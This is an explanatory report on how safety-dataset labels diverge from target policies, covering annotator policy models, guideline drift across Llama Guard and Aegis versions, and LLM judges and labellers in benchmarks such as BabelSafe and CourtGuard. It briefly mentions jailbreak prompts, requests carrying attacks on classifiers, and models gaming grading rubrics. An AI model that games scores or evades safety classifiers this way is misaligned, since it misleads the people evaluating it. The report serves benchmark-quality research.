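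Oesterling and colleagues first built a vocabulary of concepts by having GPT-4o list the safety-relevant words and phrases in the BeaverTails texts. They converted these into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning), dropped near-duplicates and grouped the rest into clusters. GPT-4o then named each cluster, so that "bullets" and "gunpowder" became "ammunition". This produced 483 concepts, such as "weaponry", "drug acquisition", "medications" and "risk mitigation".

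Next, the software turns each text into a list of 483 ones and zeros, one for each concept. It compares the text's embedding with each concept's and sets only the strongest matches to 1, about ten for a typical text. The concepts are meant to record what a text mentions, not whether the mention is harmful, so that differences between annotators show up in the next step.

Oesterling and colleagues then fit one of two simple models to each annotator's labels. The first is a logistic regression whose weights cannot be negative:

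score = *b* + *w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *w*₄₈₃*c*₄₈₃, with every *w* ≥ 0

Each *c* is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not. The starting value *b* is negative, and the model predicts "unsafe" only if the concepts present raise the score above zero. In the model fitted to GPT-4o's labels, "weaponry" has a weight of 1.33 and "instruction" 0.27. If *b* were −1.5, a text that only mentioned weapons would score −0.17 and be predicted safe, while one that gave instructions about weapons would score 0.10 and be predicted unsafe.

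The second model is a list of rules in OR-of-ANDs form. It classifies a text as unsafe if all the concepts in at least one rule are present. GPT-4o's list includes "weaponry" on its own, "substances AND harm", and "drug acquisition AND security".

Every annotator's model uses the same vocabulary, so the last step is to list the concepts or rules that appear in one annotator's model but not in another's. The list is a short summary of how the two differ.

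### How well the models fit

Oesterling and colleagues first tested the method with five LLMs as annotators, two from OpenAI and three from the Qwen family. Every pair disagreed on between 10% and 20% of the BeaverTails samples. The prompt asked only for a verdict of safe or unsafe and gave no policy, so the models' task was similar to that of Röttger's descriptive group. With a detailed policy, the models might have disagreed less.

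From this, Oesterling and colleagues estimate that 3,000 to 6,000 BeaverTails labels could change if different people relabelled the set. That is a guess about humans based on LLMs, but it is consistent with the roughly 82% agreement among the dataset's own annotators.

The next table gives the fitted models' accuracy on texts held out from training. BeaverTails is represented only by its responses about drugs and weapons.

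| Labels being predicted | BeaverTails, drugs and weapons | WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|
| Five LLM annotators, logistic regression | 73–82% | 74–79% |
| Five LLM annotators, OR-of-ANDs rules | 71–83% | 76–80% |
| The dataset's original labels, either model | 90–91% | 76–77% |

The abstract's claim of more than 80% accuracy therefore holds for only about half of the LLM annotators on BeaverTails and for none on WildGuardMix. The rule lists also catch only 47% to 78% of the texts that the LLMs labeled unsafe.

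If two LLMs disagree on 10% to 20% of texts, then one LLM's labels predict the other's with 80% to 90% accuracy. That is generally better than the accuracy of the annotator's own policy model, though the comparison is rough because the samples may not be identical. A small difference between two policy models could therefore easily be a fitting error, while a large difference that follows a clear theme is more believable.

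The original BeaverTails labels are the easiest to predict. Oesterling and colleagues suggest that those labels may be more internally consistent than the LLMs' labels. They would also be easy to predict if the annotators went largely by subject matter, as the drug filter does, and marked most answers that mention drugs or weapons as unsafe. Oesterling and colleagues describe the dataset as having no detailed guidelines, but its creators published their labeling instructions, so someone could compare the learned rules with the written ones.

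Oesterling and colleagues got a clearer result in a test with planted policies. They told GPT-4o to label texts once as "Alice", who considers weapons safe, and once as "Bob", who considers drugs safe. The concepts that appeared only in Alice's model all concerned drugs, and those that appeared only in Bob's all concerned weapons. The method can evidently detect a whole missing category, the most basic kind of scope mismatch. But the test was easy, because the vocabulary already contained many concepts for both subjects.

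Oesterling and colleagues last checked whether the concepts in a policy model influence the annotator. They had GPT-4o slightly edit texts that an LLM had labelled unsafe, removing the concepts that the policy model linked to that label, and then had the LLM label the texts again. One edit changed instructions for secretly shipping a bomb to instructions for secretly shipping a gift. Many labels changed to safe, and the policy model and the annotator agreed on a majority of the edited texts. This is decent evidence that the policy models capture more than coincidences, but replacing a bomb with a gift changes too much to confirm any particular weight in a model.

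### What the rules showed on DICES

For the human raters in DICES, Oesterling and colleagues built a new list of 54 concepts. Some specify who is acting, such as "user: seeking information" or "model: changing the subject", because the label is supposed to apply only to the chatbot's reply. The researchers fitted a rule list to each rater's labels and another to the expert labels, then looked for rules that appeared in a rater's list but not in the experts' list.

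Some raters called a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful, even when the chatbot's reply was fine. Oesterling and colleagues classify this as a misunderstanding of the task, but the task's wording may have contributed. Raters saw the last reply highlighted, yet Aroyo and colleagues describe several of the questions as checking whether "the conversation" contains harmful content. If the raters read similar wording, it was reasonable for them to judge the whole exchange.

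Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, but the experts considered these responses safe. Under the BeaverTails instructions, the raters would be right when the question is prejudiced, so a label that looks like an error in one dataset would be correct in the other.

In a third pattern, some raters thought that a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic encouraged the user to continue, but the experts again labeled it "safe". The policy apparently didn't cover this case, and the obvious fix would be to add a sentence about it.

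These patterns explain only why some raters were stricter than the experts. The crowd's majority vote was more lenient than the experts in 30% of conversations and stricter in 4%. To investigate that leniency, someone would have to reverse the subtraction and look for rules that the experts had and the raters lacked. Oesterling and colleagues describe their data as the ratings of all 123 raters, so a few of the policies they modelled may belong to the 19 people whom Aroyo and colleagues dropped for careless work.

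Oesterling and colleagues repeated the comparison for demographic groups, using the majority vote within each group. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice, and the chatbot replied with kind remarks about nature and a question about Mount Everest. Millennials considered the conversation unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. For most groups, some rules identified conversations that the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe.

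These findings are suggestive at best, because a group's distinctive rule may depend on very few of the 350 conversations. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* makes no causal claim about identity, and earlier research supports that caution. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that several studies have found that an individual's rating behaviour or moral values predict safety labels better than demographic categories do.

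Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding each group's distinctive rules to the majority's model, so that it flags anything any group considers harmful. This would restore only the stricter views that the vote removed. Röttger and colleagues cite evidence that non-Black annotators are more likely to rate African American English as toxic. People who write in African American English may want fewer of their posts flagged, and adding rules can't help them because it never reduces what the model flags.

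### Exceptions that the models cannot represent

The same restriction limits what the method can learn about any annotator. Weights cannot be negative and rules cannot contain "not", so adding a concept to a text can never make the prediction safer. Oesterling and colleagues chose this restriction because they reason that people call a text unsafe for what it contains, and to avoid silly rules such as "safe if it mentions food".

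But many real policies have exceptions, which make some content safe that would otherwise be unsafe. Imagine an annotator who marks every question about illegal drugs as unsafe unless it has a medical purpose. The annotator marks a text with the concept "drug types" as unsafe, but marks a text with both "drug types" and "medications" as safe. Neither model can reproduce both labels. In the regression, the second text's score is at least as high as the first's, whatever the weights are, and in the rule list, any rule that catches the first text also catches the second.

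Whether this matters depends on how the policy divides up the subject. The health service's policy prohibits help with making or selling drugs, which can be written without an exception as "drugs AND making" OR "drugs AND selling". A blanket ban with a medical exemption can't be written that way. If a model of the annotator who applies this ban had only the concepts "drugs" and "medical purpose", it would do best to flag all 300 of the benchmark's drug prompts and get the 100 exempt ones wrong. That would lower its accuracy over the 1,000 prompts by ten points, which nobody would notice in a model that is usually wrong about 20% of the time.

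Oesterling and colleagues' edits include an example of this. GPT-4o, acting as editor, left a description of how to make a petrol bomb unchanged and added a note that it was fictional and nobody should attempt it. GPT-4o, acting as annotator, then changed the label from unsafe to safe. This annotator appears to make a poor exception for fiction or disclaimers, which the policy model cannot express. The policy model might still have predicted the new label by accident, because an extra sentence alters the text's embedding and can push a concept below the cutoff.

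Oesterling and colleagues note that opposites can be two separate concepts, such as "model: compliant" and "model: refusing to answer". As a partial workaround, a vocabulary could likewise include "drug question with no medical purpose". But annotators would have to judge the user's purpose to decide whether that concept applies, and the concepts were supposed to be plain facts on which every annotator would agree.

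Of the four kinds of mismatch, the method is best suited to finding differences in scope. It can also find differences in unit if the concepts separate the user from the chatbot. It is most likely to miss differences in context. An investigator who suspects an unwritten exception can look for it more directly by reading the texts that mention drugs but have a "safe" label.

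## How guidelines change while the labels stay the same

A label that matched its rule when an annotator chose it can stop matching later. Guideline drift is a change in the rules, or in how annotators read them, during or after labelling. Annotators can change their standards partway through a project, a dataset's creators can rewrite its categories for the next version, and an operator can change the target policy years after labelling ended. The old labels usually stay in the file, with nothing to mark the ones that no longer fit.

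### Standards that shift during labelling

People often find out what they want from a rule only when they apply it. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners with experience building products on language models. Each spent up to 40 minutes using EvalGen, a tool for creating automatic checks of model output. In the standard task, GPT-3.5 Turbo picked out up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets and wrote a sentence about each name. EvalGen suggested criteria for this output, the participants edited them and marked some outputs good or bad, and the tool chose the checks that best matched the marks.

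Five of the nine participants changed their criteria as they graded, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. They wanted to add criteria when they saw new types of bad output, and they reinterpreted existing criteria. Two began by rejecting any output with an entity that was not a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to accept an output if most of its entities were proper nouns. One of the two also gave bad marks twice just to stay consistent with earlier marks, without thinking the outputs were bad. Annotators are normally told to be consistent, but here consistency produced labels that did not match the participant's current judgment.

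Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have settled with more time, because the participants were adapting them to whatever the model produced. They compare this to teachers who update a marking scheme as they see more students' mistakes. The study is good evidence that first drafts of criteria are unreliable, but its sessions were too short to show whether criteria settle after a week. The participants could also rewrite their own rules, which hired annotators usually can't do. The ToxicChat team could do so too, and decided partway through to count jailbreaks as toxic.

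Annotators can also drift away from guidelines that stay fixed. Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024), in *Let Guidelines Guide You*, had two people label 200 sentences from news articles as subjective or objective under written guidelines. Both reported relying more on their own criteria than on the guidelines, which they consulted mainly for hard sentences. Their agreement still rose from 0.54 in the first batch of 100 to 0.62 in the second, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance like kappa. The rise could mean that they had learned the guidelines well enough not to look at them, or that they had drifted in the same direction.

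Later work finds similar changes in criteria that models write. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes rubrics that grow during training as new errors appear, with added criteria on evidence, feasibility and attempts to game the score. The paper describes this as an improvement, and it may be one, but the same response would be graded against different criteria early in training and at the end. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) studies drift when a model reviews a rubric without human labels. It warns that when a model revises a rubric used to grade its own family of models, the criteria can come to reflect that family's standard. Neither result shows how far human annotators drift under a written safety policy.

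### Llama Guard from six categories to fourteen

Written rules also change from one version of a product to the next. Meta's 2023 paper *Llama Guard* listed six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, regulated substances, self-harm, and criminal planning. Meta's in-house red team labelled 13,997 prompts and responses using these categories.

Llama Guard 2 followed in April 2024 with 11 categories based on the MLCommons hazard list. According to Meta, it left out the list's defamation and election categories because judging them requires up-to-date facts. Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B* lists 14 categories, restoring those two and adding one for code interpreter abuse. Llama Guard 4 uses the same 14.

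Meta loosened some rules as well as adding new ones, though the numbers reflect only the additions. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives the full wording for each version, so readers can work out how a label should change. The verdicts below come from reading the rules, not from running the models.

| Chatbot's reply | Llama Guard 1 | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
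| Sympathy, with no health resources, for a user who wants to self-harm | Unsafe | Safe | Safe |
| Wine suggestions for an adult's dinner party | Depends on which published wording applies | Safe | Safe |
| Detailed legal advice on contesting a will | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| The wrong date for an election | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |

The self-harm reply shows the clearest reversal. Under the 2023 rules, any reply to such a user was inappropriate unless it provided health resources, "even if entirely supportive". The rule for Llama Guard 2 covers only content that enables, encourages or excuses self-harm, so it doesn't cover a supportive reply. Both versions have a self-harm category, so converting the old labels by matching category names would leave this reply with the wrong label.

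The wine example shows that even a version number may not identify the rule. The 2023 paper prohibits helping people to "illegally" produce, transfer or consume regulated substances, including alcohol. Meta's prompt template for the same model omits "illegally" and prohibits encouraging or assisting any consumption of alcohol.

Meta relabelled the original Llama Guard's training data under the new categories. On the new test set, the original Llama Guard had an F1 of 0.665 and Llama Guard 2 had 0.915. Meta attributes the older model's low score to the growth from six categories to 11. The error rates support this. The older model wrongly flagged only 2.7% of safe items, compared with 4.0% for Llama Guard 2, so its low F1 must come mostly from missed violations. We would expect this if the new labels prohibit things that the old rules allowed. But Llama Guard 2 is also built on a newer base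 model and had more training data, so the new categories may not explain the whole gap.

The same explanation fits the next version less well. Llama Guard 2's F1 fell from 0.915 on its own test set to 0.877 on the one Meta used for Llama Guard 3, and its false positive rate doubled to 8.1%. Extra categories would cause missed violations, not false positives, so a different mix of items or a change of threshold seems more likely.

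### Aegis and its new response labels

The second version of Aegis changed what the labels apply to but kept nearly the same categories. The 12 core categories stayed the same, and "manipulation" replaced "economic harm" among the nine smaller ones.

Aegis 1.0 gives each dialogue a single label. If a user asks how to build a bomb and the chatbot refuses, the dialogue can be labelled unsafe because of the question alone. *Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) applies the dialogue's label to the prompt and labels the response separately. Responses in safe dialogues are labelled safe, and three language models vote on responses in unsafe dialogues. The vote should label the refusal safe, although it was part of an unsafe item in Aegis 1.0 and neither the text nor the human judgement has changed. Both papers report the same 86,736 annotations by a team of 12, so the new version appears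 to reinterpret the old human labels instead of replacing them.

When Ghosh and colleagues trained a classifier with the dialogue labels applied to responses, its response F1 was 0.511 on WildGuardTest and 0.521 on XSTest. Training with the models' response labels instead raised these scores to 0.753 and 0.789, while prompt F1 changed by at most 0.03. An evaluator who used the dialogue labels to score a response classifier would make the same mistake and penalise the classifier for labelling refusals as safe.

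The revision probably also brought in part of the policy of another dataset, WildGuard, because Ghosh and colleagues chose the three models and their prompts by how well the resulting labels correlated with WildGuard's. A borderline response in Aegis 2.0 may therefore have the label WildGuard would give it, even if the Aegis guidelines imply a different one.

### When the operator changes the policy

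Even perfectly consistent labels can go out of date when the target policy changes. Nandwana and colleagues attribute policy changes to shifting cultural norms, new regulation and product changes.

On 7 January 2025, Meta loosened its rules for posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and renamed its hate speech policy "Hateful Conduct". The earlier policy prohibited calling people mentally ill because of a protected characteristic, such as religion or sexual orientation. The new text makes an exception for claims of mental illness or abnormality based on gender or sexual orientation, and cites political and religious debate as a reason. It also lets people argue for excluding a gender from military, police and teaching jobs.

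Meta's rules prohibited posts calling gay people mentally ill in December 2024 but allowed them a month later. The rules still prohibit the same claim about members of a religion. An evaluator can't update the old labels just by reversing all those for insults about mental health, because the correct label now depends on whom the post insults.

Suppose a test set contains 200 posts that annotators marked as hate speech in 2023, and the revised policy allows 30 of them. A classifier that perfectly follows the new policy flags the other 170. Measured against the old labels, it has a recall of 0.85 and an F1 of 0.92, although it has made no mistakes. If the operator compares this with last year's score, the classifier will seem to have gotten worse at finding hate speech.

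Meta did not make a matching change to Llama Guard. Its description of hate for Llama Guard 4, released in April 2025, is the same as for Llama Guard 2. It covers content that is hateful toward people because of their sexual orientation or gender identity, and content that perpetuates negative stereotypes. Meta's platform policy governs what users post, while the Llama Guard policy governs what a chatbot writes, but a dataset described only as following "Meta's policy" could contain either label for the same sentence.

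OpenAI faced a similar problem when it tested gpt-oss-safeguard on its 2022 moderation set.

### Detecting drift

The most direct check is to have annotators periodically relabel a fixed set of anchor items without seeing their earlier answers. Suppose a team has 100 borderline anchors, half of them labelled unsafe in January, and relabels them in June under the same written policy. Twelve labels change, 11 of them from safe to unsafe. Random mistakes would change labels in each direction about equally often and would produce a split this uneven less than 1% of the time, so the annotators have almost certainly become stricter.

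Borderline items make good anchors because clear cases rarely change, but using only borderline items exaggerates how much of the dataset is affected. Estimating the mismatch rate after a policy change requires a random sample relabelled under the new text. Anchors also can't detect a misreading that was there from the start, since they measure only change.

Comparing batches takes less work because it needs no extra labels. If items arrive in random order, the share marked unsafe and the agreement between annotators should both stay roughly level. Checking agreement alone isn't enough because annotators who drift together can keep agreeing. Ghosh and colleagues divided the first Aegis dataset into 11 chunks and audited 10–15% of each, which would have made such a comparison easy. But they report a single agreement figure of about 74% for the whole project, which could hide a change halfway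 through.

Storing a policy version number with each label lets an evaluator separate the labels made before a revision from those made after it. The number should point to an exact, archived text, because the same rule can be published in more than one wording, as Meta did with a Llama Guard rule. Version numbers only record changes that someone wrote down, so evaluators still need anchors, which can detect changes that nobody noticed.

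### Recording the guideline behind each label

A version number tells an evaluator which labels are old, but not which of them a revision affects. Ruggeri and colleagues propose guideline-centred annotation, in which annotators record the guidelines that apply to each item and never see the final classes. The method has two steps:

*h*(*x*) = the set of guidelines that apply to item *x*

*r*(*g*) = the class that guideline *g* leads to

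The annotator performs the first step, and the dataset's designers decide the second in advance. In a safety dataset, an item could count as unsafe if at least one of its guidelines leads to "unsafe".

If an operator decides to allow swearing, the designers change *r* for the profanity guideline and recompute the labels. A post that contains only swearing is now labeled safe, while one that also threatens somebody is still labeled unsafe, as long as the annotators recorded both violations. When a guideline's wording changes, as with Llama Guard's self-harm rule, people have to reread the items filed under it, but not the others.

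Ruggeri and colleagues tested the method with a second pair of annotators, who labelled the same 200 sentences as the first pair. The guidelines contained 12 criteria, five for subjective sentences and seven for objective ones.

| | Standard labels | Guideline-centred |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the class, first batch | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Agreement on the class, second batch | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Agreement on the guidelines, first batch | Not recorded | 0.29 |
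| Agreement on the guidelines, second batch | Not recorded | 0.39 |
| Average time per batch of 100 | About 60 minutes | About 150 minutes |

Each method had only two people, so the differences in class agreement mean little. The low agreement on guidelines matters more. The second pair chose different guidelines for 115 of the 200 sentences but still agreed on the class for 66 of those. In 58 of the 66 cases, they had no guideline in common, so they reached the same label for different reasons, which labels recording only the class would not have shown.

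Disagreement between annotators over which criterion applies also limits how useful the records are after a rule change. Ruggeri and colleagues argue that the records would reduce relabelling costs but do not test this. If one annotator files a sentence under criterion 4 and the other files it under criterion 9, a search for criterion 4 finds the sentence only in the first annotator's records. It is safer to keep every annotator's choices and reread any item that at least one of them filed under the changed criterion.

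New prohibitions are harder to handle. When Meta added its rule on specialised advice, nobody could use an existing guideline to find the legal and medical replies that had just become unsafe. Safety annotators often mark an item as safe because no prohibition applies, which leaves no rule to search by, so somebody has to recheck the items marked safe.

Recording guidelines takes two and a half times as long as ordinary labelling. At the speeds in the experiment, one annotator would need about 250 hours to record guidelines for 10,000 items and 100 hours to label them. Relabelling everything after a rule change would take another 100 hours, so recording guidelines saves time only if it replaces at least two full rounds of relabelling. For a small benchmark with a stable policy, it is quicker to relabel everything when the rules change. Ruggeri and colleagues object to recording both the guideline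 and the label, because annotators could decide on the label first and then look for a guideline to justify it.

They also tested whether models could learn from such records, using data on unfair contract terms and sexist comments. Classifiers trained on the text of the guidelines predicted the final class about as well as ordinary classifiers. But on the sexism data, about 12% of the correct classifications were based on the wrong guideline. Three small language models from 2024 did much worse when asked for guidelines than when asked for the class directly. Current models are probably better at this, but if a model is used to record guidelines, those need checking as well as its labels.

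### A new model with the same instructions

If a language model assigns the labels, replacing it with a newer version can also change them, even when the policy text stays the same. A summary of Sharma's talk at the 2025 AI Engineer Summit describes an LLM judge that gave inconsistent verdicts on the same test case after its underlying model changed. The summary has no figures. Oesterling and colleagues found 10–20% disagreement between the LLM annotators they compared, which gives some idea of the possible scale, though successive versions of one model may well differ less.

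A team can limit the problem by using a fixed, dated version of the model and storing the version's name with each label. Before switching, it can run the old and new versions on the same anchor items and read the ones they label differently. Even if the new version's labels fit the written policy better, the team has to relabel the older items before combining the two sets, or the benchmark will contain two readings of one policy.

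## LLM judges as the model tested and as the source of labels

A language model can be the system a benchmark tests or the source of the labels used to score other models. In the first case, a developer gives an LLM judge a rubric and compares its grades with human ratings. If the human raters followed a different rubric, the mismatch distorts the judge's score much as it distorts a safety classifier's. Using a model to produce the labels adds another problem, because the way it classifies harm can become part of the ground truth.

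### Judges compared with human ratings

Suppose the health service wants a judge to grade its chatbot's answers, and under its rubric an answer about a medicine fails if it doesn't refer the user to a pharmacist. The service tests the judge on 100 answers that people have already rated good or bad for general quality. They rated 30 of the answers good even though these leave out the required referral. The other 70 deserve the same grade under either standard. A judge that applies the rubric without error agrees with the human ratings 70% of the time, while one that ignores the rubric and grades general quality can agree on every answer.

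In an October 2026 experiment, *Rubrics Carry the Standard* tested how much verdicts change when only the rubric changes. Claude models graded 72 reports on security weaknesses in invented cloud systems. The experimenters had planted the weaknesses, so they knew that 24 reports were correct and 48 were flawed. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 95.8% of the correct reports when it used six hand-written checks for each system, but only 4.2% when it used twelve checks written by another Claude model. It failed every flawed report with both sets of checks. Nearly all the generated checks that correct reports failed were for something the task had never required, such as a recommendation to disable anonymous access.

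Replacing the judge made little difference with either set of checks. Across three Claude models, the hand-written checks passed 96–100% of correct reports and the generated checks passed 0–4%. The models differed widely only on a general 1-to-5 scale with a pass mark of 5, where Haiku passed 12.5% of correct reports, Sonnet 56.2% and Opus 79.2%. The scale didn't define what deserved a 5, so each model used its own standard, as human annotators do when guidelines lack detail.

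The same paper has a real example of rubric mismatch. RAGTruth is a dataset of answers and summaries based on source texts, in which people marked any claims that the sources did not support. On 160 of these responses, half of them faithful to their sources, Sonnet agreed with the human labels about 84% of the time without a rubric. With a rubric of ten checks, agreement fell to about 68%, because Sonnet passed only 41% of the faithful responses, down from 81%. One check prohibited conclusions and inferences beyond what the source directly supported, and more than half of the faithful answers to questions failed it. The annotators had accepted light inference of this kind, which combining several passages into an answer usually requires.

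Sonnet may have applied that check correctly. If a developer wanted to forbid inference, a judge that enforced the rule correctly would still score poorly against these labels. When the experimenters wrote the same ten checks as a single paragraph, Sonnet passed 75% of the faithful responses, apparently because it no longer failed a response for one borderline inference. This looser reading agreed better with the annotators, but it isn't necessarily a more accurate reading of the rubric.

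In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested the opposite failure, in which a judge does not respond to its rubric. They used a small language model to reverse the grading criteria for 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with clinician-written criteria. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, then graded each response under both versions. Its verdict reversed in only 16.8% of pairs for responses from Gemma and 32.2% for those from Llama.

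Those figures probably make the judge look worse than it was. If a criterion changes from "must name the correct dose" to "must name a wrong dose", a response that names no dose fails both, so the verdict should stay the same. Qwen2.5-7B is also a small model from 2024 that is weak at grading in general. When Bagaria and colleagues kept the criterion fixed and compared a response written to meet it with one written to violate it, the verdict changed as expected in only 37.7% of pairs.

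The Claude results suggest that recent judges follow added requirements much more closely. But neither experiment tested whether a judge will pass content it would normally consider harmful when the policy allows it, as the health service's judge would have to do with the fentanyl question. Agreement with human ratings doesn't show this either, unless the raters used the same policy.

### How a labelling model's standard enters the labels

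A capable LLM can read the target policy and label thousands of items in an afternoon, so it is an obvious source of labels that match the policy. But using it this way can make the evaluation circular. If the labelling model misreads the policy because of its own notion of harm, its errors become the ground truth, and classifiers that make the same errors score higher.

Suppose a model labels the health service's 1,000 prompts under the correct policy but marks 60 permitted harm-reduction questions as unsafe because they mention doses. A classifier that follows the policy perfectly scores 94% against these labels. A second classifier, trained on the labelling model's outputs, makes the same 60 mistakes and 20 others. Its true accuracy is 92%, but it scores 98%. In the accuracy formula, *m* is 0.06 and the second classifier's *a_D* is 0. The labelling prompt contained the correct policy,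 so comparing the prompt with the policy would not reveal the problem.

Adding labelling models helps if their mistakes are independent. If each of five models mislabels 10% of items at random, at least four of them will agree on the wrong label for only about one item in 2,000. But if all five have learned to treat any mention of a dose as dangerous, they will all mislabel the same 60 questions.

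*Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) found that models can come to agree more with each other without agreeing more with people. Five LLM judges, three from Anthropic and one each from OpenAI and Google, graded texts using the guidelines from three existing datasets. An editor model then rewrote the clauses on which the judges had disagreed most. On SummEval, a set of news summaries rated by experts, agreement among the judges rose from 0.58 to 0.65 (Krippendorff's alpha). Rewriting the same number of other clauses had little effect. The judges' agreement with the experts did not detectably change. On the other two datasets, neither kind of agreement clearly improved.

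Clarifying a disputed clause is sensible, but it requires choosing which reading is correct. In this experiment, the editor model made that choice without access to any human labels, and the experts may have read some clauses differently.

*Rubrics Carry the Standard* shows how much damage such unsupervised editing can do. When a Claude model reviewed the hand-written checks for gaps and ambiguity, it added requirements such as advice on fixing the weaknesses, and the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6%. In another rubric, it deleted a check on completeness as too vague. That check had caught every report that omitted a real weakness the rubric's writers had not anticipated, while the revised rubric caught only 8–25% of them. A team that lets one model both clarify its policy and apply it could end up with labels that consistently follow a policy the team did not choose.

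### BabelSafe's five voters

*BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) relied on models to label a benchmark of about 51,000 items in 13 language settings. GPT-5 extracted rules from 17 laws, draft laws and official guidelines on AI, and models then wrote requests and responses that broke or obeyed each rule. Five models from different companies (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen-3.5 Plus, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-V3.2) saw every item with its rule and labelled it "safe", "unsafe" or "ambiguous". Zhao and colleagues kept an item only if at least four models labelled it "safe" or at least four labelled it "unsafe".

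Giving the labellers an explicit rule is clearly better than asking them whether something is harmful. Using one rule at a time probably helps too, because *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a judge's verdict on one criterion can change with the other criteria it assesses at the same time. But the four-vote requirement removes items on which the models disagree, which are likely to include many of the borderline cases where a classifier most needs testing.

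Zhao and colleagues checked the labels by having ten people judge each of 1,040 items under the same rules. Individual judgements matched the labels 81.6% of the time on average.

| Type of item | Individual judgements matching the label |
|---|---|
| Seed requests, written directly from a rule | 88.1% |
| Refined requests, disguised as professional enquiries | 82.8% |
| Refined requests with an added attack on the classifier | 82.8% |
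| Responses | 72.6% |

The people could also make mistakes, so the 81.6% doesn't mean that 18.4% of the labels are wrong. If every label were right and each person independently made a mistake on 27.4% of responses, the majority verdict would match the label for about 89% of responses. The actual figure was 82.7%, and with 260 responses, a gap that large is unlikely to be chance. People must therefore have agreed with each other against the label more often than independent mistakes would produce. Some of those labels may be wrong, or some responses may be subtle enough to mislead most readers, and only a careful reading of those items could show which.

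GPT-5 also rewrote 1,000 unsafe responses into safe ones for the test set and wrote the explanations used to train BabelGuard-7B, the team's own classifier. The team also trained BabelGuard on request labels from the five-model vote. On the test, BabelGuard beats gpt-oss-safeguard-20b by 12 F1 points on seed requests and by five on responses, which were not in BabelSafe's training data. The larger lead on requests could mean that BabelGuard learned the labellers' standard, or only that it was trained on similar requests. Scoring both models against the human majority on the 1,040 checked items would help separate the two explanations.

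The scores of the fixed-taxonomy classifiers are harder to interpret. BabelSafe's rules include duties that ordinary safety taxonomies don't cover, such as conformity marking under the European Union's AI Act. Qwen3Guard's 8B model, which did not receive the rules, has an F1 of 0.08 on refined requests. BabelGuard-7B and gpt-oss-safeguard received the relevant rule with each item, which probably explains much of their advantage.

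### CourtGuard's corrections to human labels

Suleymanov and colleagues used CourtGuard, their LLM debating system, to correct labels in existing benchmarks. They reviewed cases in which CourtGuard's label differed from the original, and changed the original only if three human auditors all accepted CourtGuard's reasoning. The audit changed 22 labels (14.67%) in their BeaverTails sample and 39 (14.44%) in their ToxicChat sample.

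Requiring three people to agree is a reasonable safeguard against hasty changes, but an auditor who reads an argument for one verdict may be easier to persuade than one who starts with only the policy and the item. The audit also left unchanged every label that CourtGuard agreed with, so any errors that CourtGuard shared with the labels remained.

The audit could only raise CourtGuard's score, because each accepted change replaced a label that contradicted CourtGuard's verdict with one that matched it. Across all 1,785 items, one version's accuracy rose from 85.5% to 90.7%, and its lead over Llama Guard 4 grew from 10 points to 12. The changes could not have narrowed this gap even if they had all been wrong, yet Suleymanov and colleagues present the wider gap as the result of removing label noise.

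The paper describes the audit as focusing on content that CourtGuard flagged and the benchmark did not. But its published counts imply that the audit changed at least 37 labels from safe to unsafe and at least 55 in the other direction, from unsafe to safe.

Suleymanov and colleagues call the original labels incorrect in the main text, but write more cautiously in the appendix that the changes "do not imply the original benchmark is 'wrong'", since they often reflect different policies or units of annotation. The published examples support the more cautious view. The last column of this table gives the most likely explanation for each change. These explanations are based on short excerpts and on the datasets' rules as Suleymanov and colleagues describe them, except for BeaverTails, whose instructions are public.

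| Dataset and exchange | Original label | Audited label | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench: the model writes a convincing bomb threat on request | Safe | Unsafe | Label error |
| HarmBench: the model outlines precursors and steps for making fentanyl | Safe | Unsafe | Label error or threshold mismatch, depending on the detail given |
| HarmBench: a user asks for garages that strip stolen cars, and the model suggests contacting the police and checking junkyards | Safe | Unsafe | Mistake in the audit |
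| JailJudge: the model offers to write panic-inducing fake news, but the excerpt contains no article | Safe | Unsafe | Threshold mismatch |
| BeaverTails: the model gives the share of taxi drivers from minority groups | Unsafe | Safe | Policy mismatch |

HarmBench tests whether an attack makes a model produce harmful content. Suleymanov and colleagues explain that it counts an attack as successful only if the output is an unambiguous instance of the harmful behaviour. A finished bomb threat seems to meet that standard, so the label "safe" looks wrong under HarmBench's own rule. A general outline of drug synthesis might not meet it, but could still violate a policy against enabling drug crimes.

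In the taxi example, by contrast, the annotators probably followed the BeaverTails rule against presenting such statistics without caution, and the audit replaced their label with one that fits a different policy.

### Cinnamon and raw eggs for diabetes

One of the main examples in the audit comes from JailJudge, a benchmark for judging whether attacks on chatbots succeed. A user asks for the steps for treating diabetes with cinnamon and raw eggs. The model replies that the mixture can help regulate blood sugar and explains how to prepare it. JailJudge labels the exchange safe, but Suleymanov and colleagues changed the label to unsafe under the MLCommons policy.

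The response is bad medical advice, and someone who relied on it might delay proper treatment, but whether the original label is an error depends on JailJudge's own guidelines. Suleymanov and colleagues say that JailJudge counts a response as a successful attack if it breaks the benchmark's policy rules, which they describe as closely aligned with those of MLCommons. If JailJudge's rules prohibit unsupported health advice, the label is probably an error; otherwise, this is a scope mismatch.

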